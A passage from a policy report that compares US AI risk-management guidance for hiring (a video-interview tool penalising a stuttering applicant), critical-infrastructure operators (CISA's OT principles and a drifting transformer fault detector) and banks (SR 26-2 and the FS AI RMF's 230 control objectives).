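Employers don't have to follow this order. PEAT also sorts the guidance by job, so readers can start with the parts relevant to them. Business Management Daily's *DOL offers a framework for AI hiring decisions* reports that executives get tasks such as setting up an inventory, and recruiters get tasks such as handling accommodation requests.

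An accommodation is a change that gives a disabled person a fair chance, such as extra time on a test. PEAT's version is broad and, according to Fisher Phillips, recommends a process for applicants who are uncomfortable with AI in hiring. The firm knew of no federal or state law at the time that explicitly required employers to grant such requests automatically. An applicant whose disability affects the result has a stronger claim, because the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) may require an accommodation.

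### A video interview and a stutter

A hypothetical insurer wants to hire claims handlers, who will work mostly in writing. It has 2,000 applicants and is thinking of buying software that scores recorded video interviews. The software awards up to 70 points for the content of the answers, which it judges from an automatic transcript, and up to 30 for fluency, which it judges from pace and pauses. Applicants need at least 70% of the available points to go on to a manager, and one in four passes.

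One applicant gives strong answers but stutters. The software deducts points for her pauses and also gets some of her words wrong, which lowers her content score.

| Version of the test | Content | Fluency | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software as sold | 45 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 54% | Rejected |
| No fluency score | 45 of 70 | Not counted | 64% | Rejected |
| Transcript corrected by a person | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 69% | Rejected |
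| Both changes | 60 of 70 | Not counted | 86% | Passes |

The insurer should therefore not accept a vendor's assurance that switching off the fluency score solves the problem, and should also ask about the transcripts. A training session recorded in the Federal Exchange on Employment and Disability's *Digital Accessibility in the Federal Sector* (2026) suggests asking any vendor how it tested the tool for accessibility with disabled users. If the vendor never tested it with people who stutter, the insurer could run its own trial before signing a contract.

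The legal review should also raise doubts about the fluency score. Upturn's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* is a letter to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. It describes EEOC guidance that a tool measuring speech patterns may violate the ADA if it screens out disabled people who could do the job. The insurer would struggle to show that a job writing to customers requires speaking without pauses.

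A statistical test could easily miss the problem. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 applicants stutter and the software rejects all of them. If the insurer knew who they were, it would have strong evidence of a problem. With a pass rate of one in four, fair software would reject all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. But many applicants don't tell employers about a disability. If only four of them did, the insurer would have little evidence, because fair software would reject all four about 32% of the time. For disabilities, trials with disabled users and a good accommodation process may therefore catch more than the group comparisons employers use for race or sex.

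The accommodation process works only if applicants know they need it. Before the interview, the insurer should tell them that software will score their speech and that they can instead answer in writing or talk to a person. It could also offer these options to everyone without asking for a reason, which would help people who don't want to disclose a disability.

The manager sees only the 500 applicants who pass, so the software in effect makes the final decision for the other 1,500 without human oversight. Gray and Rice (2026) argue in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* that people overseeing AI need enough information and authority to question and override its results. The insurer could have a recruiter watch a sample of the rejected applicants' interviews, including every one that the software had trouble transcribing.

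If the applicant appeals, the insurer should record an accessibility failure and look for other people with the same problem, instead of just correcting her score. Under the last focus area, the insurer should later check whether applicants who use the alternatives pass at a similar rate to everyone else. A much lower rate could mean the alternatives are unfair too.

### What each document adds

The State Department's profile would help the insurer explain why the applicant's rejection is wrong even if the software saves money and works well for most people. The profile bases this on equal protection, a norm that applies in every country. It would also prompt the insurer to ask whether it needs AI for interviews. But it would not help a recruiter decide what to ask a vendor or what to offer someone who stutters.

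PEAT's framework is more useful for those tasks because it follows the work of buying and running a tool and includes an accommodation process that has no specific equivalent in the AI RMF. The framework's weakness is that some steps depend on standards that don't exist yet. Kelley, Wang and O'Brien, in *DOL Issues "AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework" Through Non-Governmental Organization*, object that the framework relies heavily on outside audits even though auditors have not agreed how to audit AI, let alone how to test it for disability discrimination.

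Kelley and colleagues, who advise employers, also complain that no employers attended the 2023 meeting that began the project and that none could comment directly on the draft. Employers did take part in listening sessions. A profile by a landlords' association has the opposite problem, since the people harmed may have no say in it. Disability advocates had a larger role here, but the employers who would have to carry out the profile had less reason to see it as their own.

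### Standing since 2025

The U.S. Department of State has archived its profile. The profile was still on the department's main website on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. It is now on a separate site for Biden administration material, under a banner saying that the department does not update the content. The archive covers the department's output from January 2021 to January 2025, so the move does not show that officials singled out the profile or formally withdrew it. Anyone can still use it, but readers should not take it as current policy, and NIST no longer recommends it on its main page about the framework.

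The hiring framework's status is less clear. The U.S. Department of Labor still has its 2024 announcement online, with a notice that older news releases may not reflect current policy. It still funds PEAT, which promised new tools on its home page in October 2026 but did not mention the framework there. At the training session in June 2026, the Federal Exchange on Employment and Disability referred people to a newer PEAT guide with four stages, from recruiting to retaining workers. Neither PEAT nor the department appears to have announced the framework's withdrawal, but both seem to have turned to other resources.

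The department's emphasis has also changed. HR Dive (2026) reported in August that Julie Hocker, the head of the department's disability employment office, told a conference that AI is "busting down barriers" for workers. But the slides from June still warn of hiring tools that penalise unusual speech patterns.

Employers using the 2024 framework should check its legal references. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and the pages were still missing in March 2026, according to The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The underlying laws remain in force, and some states have added their own. Illinois, for example, has required employers since January 2026 to disclose their use of AI to applicants, which makes part of PEAT's voluntary advice mandatory there.

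There is little evidence that organisations have used either document. The Zero Project's *An AI framework promoting inclusive employer practices for workers with disabilities* (2024) reports that more than 54,000 people used PEAT's AI resources between 2023 and mid-2024, but that was before the hiring framework came out. Digital Government Hub lists the framework in a library of guidance for the public sector, on a page titled *AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework*, and the American Foundation for the Blind cites it. This suggests that people know about the framework, but it doesn't show that any employer has changed how it hires.

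Industry has produced its own guidance. Gray and Rice wrote theirs for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, with a working group that included experts from LinkedIn and Workday. They organise their governance advice around the AI RMF's four functions and cite NIST repeatedly, but their notes do not cite PEAT's framework. They divide duties between the vendor and the employer, and treat software that infers anxiety or enthusiasm from an employee's writing as higher risk. Workday has a direct stake in the subject because it is defending a lawsuit alleging that its screening software discriminates against applicants by race, age and disability.

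## The critical infrastructure profile and federal guidance for operators

Wrongly cutting off a town's water does damage that is harder to undo than wrongly rejecting a job applicant, whom the employer can usually still interview later. The US government treats 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, water, transport and communications. Hospitals and banks are also included but have their own frameworks. NIST is planning a profile for all these sectors but has so far published only a two-page concept note. For now, operators have to work from the AI RMF and three other federal documents, two from 2024 and one from December 2025.

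### Old equipment and physical consequences

Many operators depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers have used statistics and automation in OT for years, but learned models are harder to integrate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives several reasons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the guide with eight other agencies, six of them from outside the United States.

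One reason is that many sites run older equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing power, so a model may have trouble getting usable data from it. Another is that a controller may have to react within a strict time limit, and an AI system that gives the right answer too late is no help. Models can also drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data. A factory can cause this by changing its production process, even if the model stays the same.

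Large language models are particularly hard to predict. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers, some of which may be false. CISA concludes that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It means physical safety, because OT systems control things like dams, chemicals and traffic.

Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF calls for a demonstration that a system can fail safely, but the safe response differs between sectors. A lift can stop until an engineer arrives, but a water utility that stops its pumps may protect the pipes and leave the fire hydrants dry. An operator needs to know which outcome to design for, and a framework written for every sector can't specify that.

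### NIST's concept note

NIST announced its profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile will guide operators towards practices to consider when they adopt AI, and then help them communicate their requirements "in an actionable way" to their own teams, developers and others in the supply chain.

Communicating requirements to vendors could matter as much as the practices, since an operator that buys a model can't change how the vendor built it. A vendor won't know what to build if a water utility asks only for a "trustworthy" pump controller, so the utility could instead specify that the controller must return to a fixed schedule within two seconds of losing a pressure sensor. Sheh and Stanley do not specify whether such requirements will be contract clauses, a checklist or something else, or what an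 operator should do if a vendor refuses them.

They describe eight kinds of system that operators might use, with features that could make each more trustworthy.

| Example system | Features that could improve trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| AI agents that respond to cyberattacks | Tested and verified limits on what they do |
| Monitoring of plants and facilities | Protection against manipulated inputs, and checks for conditions outside the range that tests have covered |
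| Diagnostic assistants | Lists of the AI components inside them, and reasons that an auditor can trace |
| Models that combine learning with physics and explicit rules to keep a system stable | Performance guarantees that others can verify |
| Autonomous robots and vehicles | Several kinds of sensor, backup safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers |
| Digital twins, or software replicas, for managing critical data centres | Operation through emergencies without overloading fragile local utilities |
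| Systems that optimise operations | A gradual, visible decline in bad conditions, with alerts to supervisors |
| Monitoring of compliance and risk | Explanations and human oversight |

One set of instructions will not suit all eight, because no one may notice if a compliance monitor takes an extra minute, but a robot that reacts a second late could injure someone. Some of the features are also hard to build. For example, it is not obvious how a vendor would give a verifiable guarantee for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

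Sheh and Stanley name several requirements that the profile will address. They do not define them, though they plan to reconcile the definitions that different fields use. In ordinary engineering usage, they mean roughly this:

- Deterministic behaviour: the same inputs always produce the same output.
- Explainability: an engineer can find out why the system made a recommendation.
- Graceful degradation: when conditions worsen, the system loses performance gradually instead of stopping suddenly.
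- Fail-safe operation: when the system does fail, it leaves the equipment in a safe state.
- Adversarial robustness: the system keeps working when someone tries to deceive it, for example with false sensor readings. Sheh and Stanley want this at every stage of a system's life.
- Rigorous TEVV, NIST's term for checking that a system works as required.
- Visibility across the supply chain: operators know where a model and its parts come from, and developers know what operators need.

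Most of these build on outcomes already in the AI RMF. Deterministic behaviour is the clearest addition, because none of the 72 subcategories mentions it. Its value is easy to overrate, since a deterministic model can still miss the same fault every time.

The concept note is not a profile. It doesn't select, rank or interpret any subcategories, so an operator can't use it to compare current and target practices. NIST is still collecting information about uses of AI, existing policies that need reinterpreting, and points where guidance is confusing or contradictory. The project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, invites people from every sector to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) asks the standards community to suggest documents the profile should align with.

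NIST does not appear to have followed the concept note with a draft by early December 2026. At the end of September, its topic page still listed the concept note under the AI RMF. The profile may have to account for the coming revision of the AI RMF.

### The Homeland Security documents of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024. CISA led the work and organised the advice around the AI RMF's four functions. The guidelines start from federal agencies' risk assessments for each sector. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that these agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most commonly for prediction. Operators had mainly used AI for work they had already partly automated.

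DHS divides the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists supply chain weaknesses, inconsistent maintenance, and too much or too little reliance on AI as examples of such failures.

The assessments behind the guidelines did not measure the level of risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined all 17 assessments. Every assessment identified uses of AI, and 16 fully set out ways to reduce the risks. But only one identified how likely the risks were, and none combined likelihood with impact. The agencies had just 90 days, and DHS's instructions were incomplete. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

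An operator could therefore learn from the guidelines what might go wrong but would get less help deciding which risk to deal with first. Likelihood is probably the hardest thing to estimate for a technology that many operators have only begun to use. Federal agencies may also have less reason to keep trying to estimate it, since in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that required the assessments.

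DHS published its second document, the Roles and Responsibilities Framework, on 14 November 2024. Alston & Bird, another law firm, says it is voluntary and complements earlier federal guidance. It covers five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), DHS looks at each group's part in securing environments, designing systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely and monitoring its effects. These areas overlap with NIST's four functions but do not match them one to one. Monitoring belongs mostly to Measure, for example, and data governance involves both Govern and Manage.

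The framework recommends that operators protect their AI systems with strong cybersecurity and tell the public how they use AI to provide services. Its advice to others may be more useful to operators. AI developers, for example, should test for failure modes and vulnerabilities, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. A utility could review these recommendations with a vendor before signing a contract. The AI RMF mostly leaves companies to decide who does what.

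The current standing of both DHS documents is unclear. CISA led the work on the guidelines, but its 2025 principles for operational technology list the AI RMF as a resource and omit both documents.

### The principles for operational technology

The 2025 principles are the most detailed of the three documents. CISA and its partners tell operators to understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The principles focus on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, though federal advice on agents now goes further.

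Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI. CISA illustrates this with a fictional organisation that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the organisation sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The system must not push network use above 80% of capacity, and false alarms must be rare.

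CISA's example is far more specific than anything in the concept note, but it has odd omissions. CISA puts no number on "rare". The only risk it names is replacing equipment too early, and it sets no limit on missed failures, which would probably be worse.

If the operator goes ahead, it should test the system on separate equipment, then under more realistic conditions, and only then in production. It should prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. People should stay involved in critical decisions, and staff should keep the skills to run the equipment by hand. The operator should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI.

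The table compares the principles with the 2024 guidelines. The match is approximate for the principles, because CISA did not organise them by function.

| Function | DHS guidelines, 2024 | OT principles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Take responsibility for safety and security, and be open about both | Get senior leaders' commitment, assign roles, train staff and negotiate contracts with vendors |
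| Map | Understand where the organisation uses AI and what the risks are there | Compare AI with other technologies and set requirements in advance |
| Measure | Find repeatable ways to measure and monitor risks | Test outside production first, log inputs and outputs, and watch for drift |
| Manage | Put controls in place and maintain them | Fall back to conventional automation or manual work, and plan for AI failures |

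The principles are not a profile by the test described earlier, because CISA does not connect them to the AI RMF's subcategories. CISA refers operators to the AI RMF once they have decided that AI is the best option. An operator that wanted a profile could still take much of its content from the principles.

### A fault detector that changes without notice

Suppose an electric utility has 2,000 transformers in its substations, some of them 40 years old. It buys a model that uses temperatures and other measurements to flag transformers likely to fail within a month. The model runs on the vendor's servers, and its output is only advisory. In a typical month, five transformers are developing faults. The model flags four of them, along with about ten healthy ones. Crews can inspect 20 transformers a month, so they check all of the flagged ones, about 14 in total.

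The vendor then retrains the model on data from other customers, most of whom have newer equipment, and installs the update overnight without telling anyone. The new version still catches four faults in five, but it often misclassifies old transformers as faulty based on their readings, and it flags 60 healthy ones a month instead of ten. The crews can check only 20 of the 64 alarms. If they choose at random, they will find about one real fault a month instead of four.

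The vendor might not notice anything wrong, because the share of faults caught is unchanged and overall accuracy has fallen only from about 99.5% to 97%. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, which would show the problem immediately.

Several of CISA's other recommendations would help too. If the utility tracks the model's output, it will see alarms rise from 14 to 64. If it has set a threshold of, say, 30 alarms a month, it will stop using the model and go back to fixed temperature limits and scheduled inspections. This works only if its crews still know how to do the job that way.

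A different update could be more dangerous and much harder to spot. Suppose it leaves false alarms at ten a month but makes the model catch only two faults in five. The monthly total falls from 14 alarms to 12, which looks like ordinary variation, and the utility learns about the missed faults only when transformers fail. Even then, one bad month is weak evidence that the update made the model worse, because the old version would also catch two or fewer out of five about 6% of the time.

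The utility therefore needs to test each update before using it. It could keep the readings from 200 past faults and run every new version on them. The old model would catch about 160 of the faults and the new one about 80, so the utility would know within a day that the update was worse. But it can do this only if it knows an update is coming and can keep the old version until the test is done.

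CISA does not specifically recommend advance notice of routine model updates. It tells operators to negotiate contracts that give them explicit details of a product's AI features and let them control when those features are on. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, but a vendor that believes its update is an improvement has no such sign to disclose.

The electricity industry's mandatory rules may not catch the change either. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the bulk power system, including CIP-010, which covers configuration changes to important computer systems. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline that a utility records under CIP-010, so the update may never go through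 the utility's change process. It adds that some AI tools fall outside these standards but still carry operational risk. A fault detector that only gives advice might be one of them.

The concept note's requirements would cover much of the problem if NIST made them specific enough. The table applies them to the fault detector.

| Requirement | What the utility might ask for | What federal guidance leaves open |
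|---|---|---|
| Deterministic behaviour | The same readings give the same result until the utility approves a new version | Whether the requirement applies across versions |
| Explainability | Each alarm shows the readings that caused it | Whether current methods are good enough for OT, which CISA calls an open question |
| Graceful degradation | If a sensor breaks, the model uses the others and marks its result as less certain | How uncertain a usable result may be |
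| Fail-safe operation | The utility can return to its old inspection method the same day | When it should do so |
| Adversarial robustness | The vendor tests the model with falsified readings | Which attacks the model must withstand |
| TEVV | The model passes a test on past faults before every update | The minimum share of faults caught and the maximum number of false alarms |
| Supply-chain visibility | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of an update and describes the new training data | Whether vendors should announce routine updates |

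NIST probably can't fill in every number in the last column, because a missed fault is more serious at some substations than at others. It could still recommend the notice period and the test on past faults, which would suit most utilities. Both already fit under Manage 3.1 of the AI RMF, which calls for regular monitoring of third-party risks.

Technical standards do not yet fill these gaps. CISA notes that current international standards for AI mostly suit office and business systems rather than operational technology (OT), and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure.

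### Faster adoption and the case for voluntary guidance

Critics argue that operators cannot wait long for a profile. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, warns that operators are adopting AI faster than the country can safeguard against its risks. It compares the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper calls for safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

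They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Data centres need power, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly rely on AI. The utility in the example could lose its fault detector in a power cut, just when its crews were trying to find which transformers had failed. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to take over if it fails.

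AI adoption appears to have moved quickly. In the early 2024 assessments, agencies reported relatively little use of AI for forecasting, optimisation and simulation, according to Industrial Cyber. By October 2026, the National Academies (2026) described companies as quickly developing and deploying AI tools throughout the electricity system. One question at its workshop that month was whether AI agents can realistically be expected to run the grid autonomously. These descriptions do not show how often AI has failed or how well operators have protected themselves.

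The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* focuses more on attackers, who already use AI to find weaknesses in industrial controllers. The coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and published 18 recommendations in November 2026. It wants resilience, including the ability to cope with disruption, to be a central aim of US policy on AI security. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile also covers such attacks. An operator that prepares to run without its AI tools gains some protection from both attackers and careless vendors.

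The main argument for voluntary guidance is that it can be specific and quick to use. The law firm Morrison Foerster contrasts the DHS roles framework with the EU's AI Act, which sets legal requirements for AI in critical infrastructure but leaves companies to work out how to meet them. DHS wrote its recommendations with the industry, so companies can apply them directly. The firm suggested in January 2025 that they might become standard practice. A single binding rule would also be hard to apply to dams, railways and telephone networks alike.

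Voluntary guidance is more likely to work for critical infrastructure than for hiring or tenant screening, because a utility bears some of the damage when a transformer fails. The vendor knows when the model has changed but has less incentive to follow the guidance, because it does not have to repair the transformer. A small utility may have too little bargaining power to insist on notice of every update. If hundreds of utilities used the same notice clause from a NIST profile, vendors would find it harder to refuse and would have only one request to meet. If vendors still refused, regulators would have a good case for making notice compulsory, even if they left the rest of the guidance voluntary.

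## Financial services and the 230 control objectives

When NIST published the AI RMF, banks already had a method for dealing with unreliable models, and examiners checked how they used it. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had set out that method in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The financial industry had adapted the AI RMF into its own framework in February 2026, which covers those systems and contains 230 control objectives. A control objective states what a safeguard must accomplish. It is more specific than one of NIST's outcomes but lets the bank choose the safeguard.

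### Model risk management before generative AI

Banks use models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for financial damage when a bank acts on a model that is wrong, or uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. SR 11-7 established four main practices for managing it, and all four survive in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026):

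- Inventory: the bank keeps a list of the models it is using or developing, with enough detail to understand their risks.
- Independent validation: people who can judge the model objectively check its design, data and results, generally before the bank first uses it.
- Effective challenge: experts outside the development team question the model's assumptions. They need enough standing in the bank to get it changed.
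- Monitoring: the bank keeps comparing the model's performance with what it expected, because customers and markets change.

Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets builds a machine-learning model that approves or refuses personal loans. The model predicts that 3% of approved borrowers will default. The bank lends to 10,000 people and expects about 300 defaults, but 450 borrowers default. If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would rarely exceed about 335 by chance.

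Borrowers do not default independently, though, since a recession hurts many of them at once. The validators therefore check whether other lenders had a similar rise. They find that most of the extra defaults come from people with irregular incomes, who were rare in the training data, so the model is probably at fault. The inventory shows that the bank also uses the model's score to set credit card limits, so the same error affects a second product.

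The validators recommend that staff review all applications from people with irregular incomes. The head of lending objects because this would slow sales. Effective challenge matters most here, because correctly identifying the problem doesn't help if the lending team can ignore the validators.

### The 2026 revision and what it excludes

SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and specialist teams, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But the industry complained that the guidance had come to be applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks.

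On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is less specific about how to manage model risk, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe banking practice.

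The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other machine-learning models. SR 26-2 therefore applies to the example bank's loan model but not to a customer chatbot built on a large language model, even if the chatbot gives thousands of customers the wrong information about fees.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks must now sort out for themselves many of the problems of AI, and especially of agents. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the exclusion does not free banks from managing those problems. The Federal Reserve takes the same position in a footnote that leaves the choice of controls for excluded systems to each bank's own risk management.

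The agencies promised to issue a public request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo*. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Examiners have received more help than banks have. In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November, the OCC published its own framework for examiners, which it considers most applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendor risk.

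The OCC has a useful approach to ranking systems, in which a bank may classify each one by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves with the OCC's framework, so a bank that wants a detailed guide written for its own use needs another source.

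### The industry's framework and Treasury's part in it

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) in February 2026. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial organisations took part, from credit unions to multinational banks, and NIST played a major role. KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services to firms that adopt it.

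The Treasury Department supported the work through a group of financial executives and federal and state regulators. It announced six resources on 18 February in *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* (2026). It released the first two, the FS AI RMF and an AI Lexicon, the next day, according to Paul Hastings' *Daily Financial Regulation Update* (2026). The other four were out by 26 March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

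The Lexicon gives lawyers, engineers and managers common definitions of AI terms. These definitions can affect which safeguards a bank uses. For example, a vendor might call its chatbot an "agent" because it holds a conversation, while the bank's security team reserves that word for software that can move money. ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) reports that the definitions draw on industry standards and government sources. They are optional and do not represent an official Treasury view, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The OCC has since attached a separate lexicon to its framework for examiners, so banks may need to compare the two.

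The FS AI RMF is voluntary too. Treasury's role gives it prominence but does not turn it into a regulation.

### From questionnaire to evidence

The framework's four parts include an adoption-stage questionnaire, a risk and control matrix, and a guidebook. A bank starts with the questionnaire, which places it in one of four stages according to how it uses AI. The matrix then lists the control objectives for that stage and links each one to a risk, an AI RMF subcategory and one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. The guidebook explains how to use both.

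The reference guide is the most detailed part. According to KPMG, it provides five example controls and four examples of evidence for every control objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 pieces of evidence in all. KPMG warns that following these examples does not guarantee that a bank will satisfy its regulators.

The stages are cumulative. The table combines KPMG's descriptions with the counts in FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook*.

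| Stage | How the organisation uses AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions and no modern AI systems | 21 |
| Minimal | Isolated tools for non-critical tasks, with no customer-facing use or sensitive data | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical decisions; no in-house models | 193 |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or in-house models | 230 |

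At the last stage, Govern has 81 objectives, Map 47, Measure 59 and Manage 43. Govern averages more than four objectives per NIST subcategory, while Measure averages fewer than three. CRI thus added the most detail on policies and responsibilities, although the AI RMF also gives little detail on which tests to run.

To show how the levels fit together, the table traces Govern 1.1, on legal requirements, down to something an examiner could inspect at the example bank. The first three rows paraphrase the framework's text as KPMG reproduces it. The last three are hypothetical and do not use CRI's wording.

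| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Category: Govern 1 | Policies and practices for managing AI risk are in place, transparent and effective |
| Subcategory: Govern 1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents legal requirements |
| Control objective: Govern 1.1.1 | The organisation finds the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into its policies and operations, and checks compliance as they change |
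| Risk statement | The bank breaks lending law because no one has checked how the law applies to its loan model |
| Example control | Before each new version goes live, compliance staff compare the reasons in 100 refusal letters with the factors that lowered those applicants' scores most |
| Evidence | A signed record of the test, a list of the letters with wrong reasons, and the results of a second test after the repair |

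The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Suppose a test of a bank's rejection letters finds seven that cite low income, although the model marked those applicants down mainly for short job histories. These applicants might look for better-paid work when they only needed to stay in their jobs longer. An examiner could find this problem in the test record but not in the bank's written policy.

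The Cyber Risk Institute's (CRI) *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, describes CRI's control objectives as a "fourth tier" beneath NIST's three. The objectives make the AI RMF easier to carry out and to check. But the text of Govern 1.1.1 is not specific to finance, and a hospital could adopt it word for word. The same is true of most of the ten objectives that Braswell (2026) summarises in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, such as writing a policy on acceptable uses of AI.

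The FS AI RMF is a borderline profile. It formally qualifies because CRI attached every objective to a NIST subcategory and selected objectives for each stage, but much of the wording tells an organisation what to do without adding much knowledge of financial services. A bank has to get that knowledge from the framework's examples, its references to financial rules, or the bank's own lawyers.

### A credit model and a chatbot

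The example bank also wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about accounts and fees. The chatbot uses a vendor's large language model and cannot move money or change an account.

CRI designed the questionnaire to classify organisations, not single systems. To show the effect of each system, the table compares two hypothetical banks on the questionnaire's six dimensions. One bank's only AI is the credit model, and the other's is the chatbot.

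| Dimension | Bank with only the credit model | Bank with only the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Business impact | Decides who gets a loan | Affects customer service but makes no critical decisions |
| Governance | Has validators and model policies | Has a policy on vendors but none on generative AI |
| Deployment | Runs a model it built | Uses a model on the vendor's servers |
| Third-party AI | Buys credit reports but no AI | Depends on the vendor's model |
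| Goals | Wants to automate car loans next | Wants to answer more questions with the same staff |
| Data | Uses incomes, debts and payment records | Receives whatever customers type, including personal details |
| Likely stage | Embedded: 230 objectives | Evolving: 193 objectives |

The credit model seems to fit the Embedded stage because it makes autonomous decisions using sensitive data and the bank built it in-house. The chatbot interacts with customers too much for the Minimal stage, but it makes no critical decisions.

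Both results are debatable. The Embedded stage also describes AI that an organisation has integrated across its business, which hardly fits a single credit model. The model's owner could argue for the Evolving stage and drop 37 objectives. FTI Consulting points out that the questionnaire is subjective, so two similar banks could well reach different answers.

A more serious problem is that the stages barely distinguish the two systems. The bank with the chatbot gets 84% as many objectives as the bank that lets a model decide who can borrow. A bank with both systems gets all 230, and its stage does not show which objectives matter most for each system. The bank should probably prioritize fairness tests for the credit model. For the chatbot, it might start with Govern 6.1.1, on choosing third-party AI, and Manage 3.1.5, on monitoring vendors and their contracts.

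Now suppose the bank lets the chatbot refund fees of up to $200. Under the OCC's approach, the chatbot becomes riskier because it has more authority. The bank's adoption stage stays the same because it was already at the highest stage. The bank would need another way to notice the change, such as rating each system separately.

The questionnaire would have been more useful with a rating for each system, even if, as its defenders can reply, it is only a starting point. A bank can apply the AI RMF's Map, Measure and Manage functions to one system at a time, and CRI kept that structure. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* says the framework's tools help institutions evaluate individual uses of AI.

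The framework helps most with the chatbot, because the bank already had a way to manage the credit model.

| Source | Credit model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Applies | Does not apply |
| OCC framework for examiners | Less applicable | More applicable |
| FS AI RMF | Applies | Applies |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applies to every decision | May apply if answers influence lending |

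The chatbot also needs different tests. A validator can compare the credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but a chatbot's answers vary even when customers ask the same question. CRI recommends continuous monitoring for generative systems, with consistency checks on their answers and reviews by subject experts.

For example, bank staff could review 500 of the chatbot's 50,000 conversations each month. If they find ten wrong answers about fees, the chatbot is probably misleading about 1,000 customers a month. The framework gives the bank a process for finding and recording that problem, but none of the objectives that Braswell summarises sets an acceptable error rate. The bank has to set one itself, as it would under the AI RMF.

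### The burden on small firms

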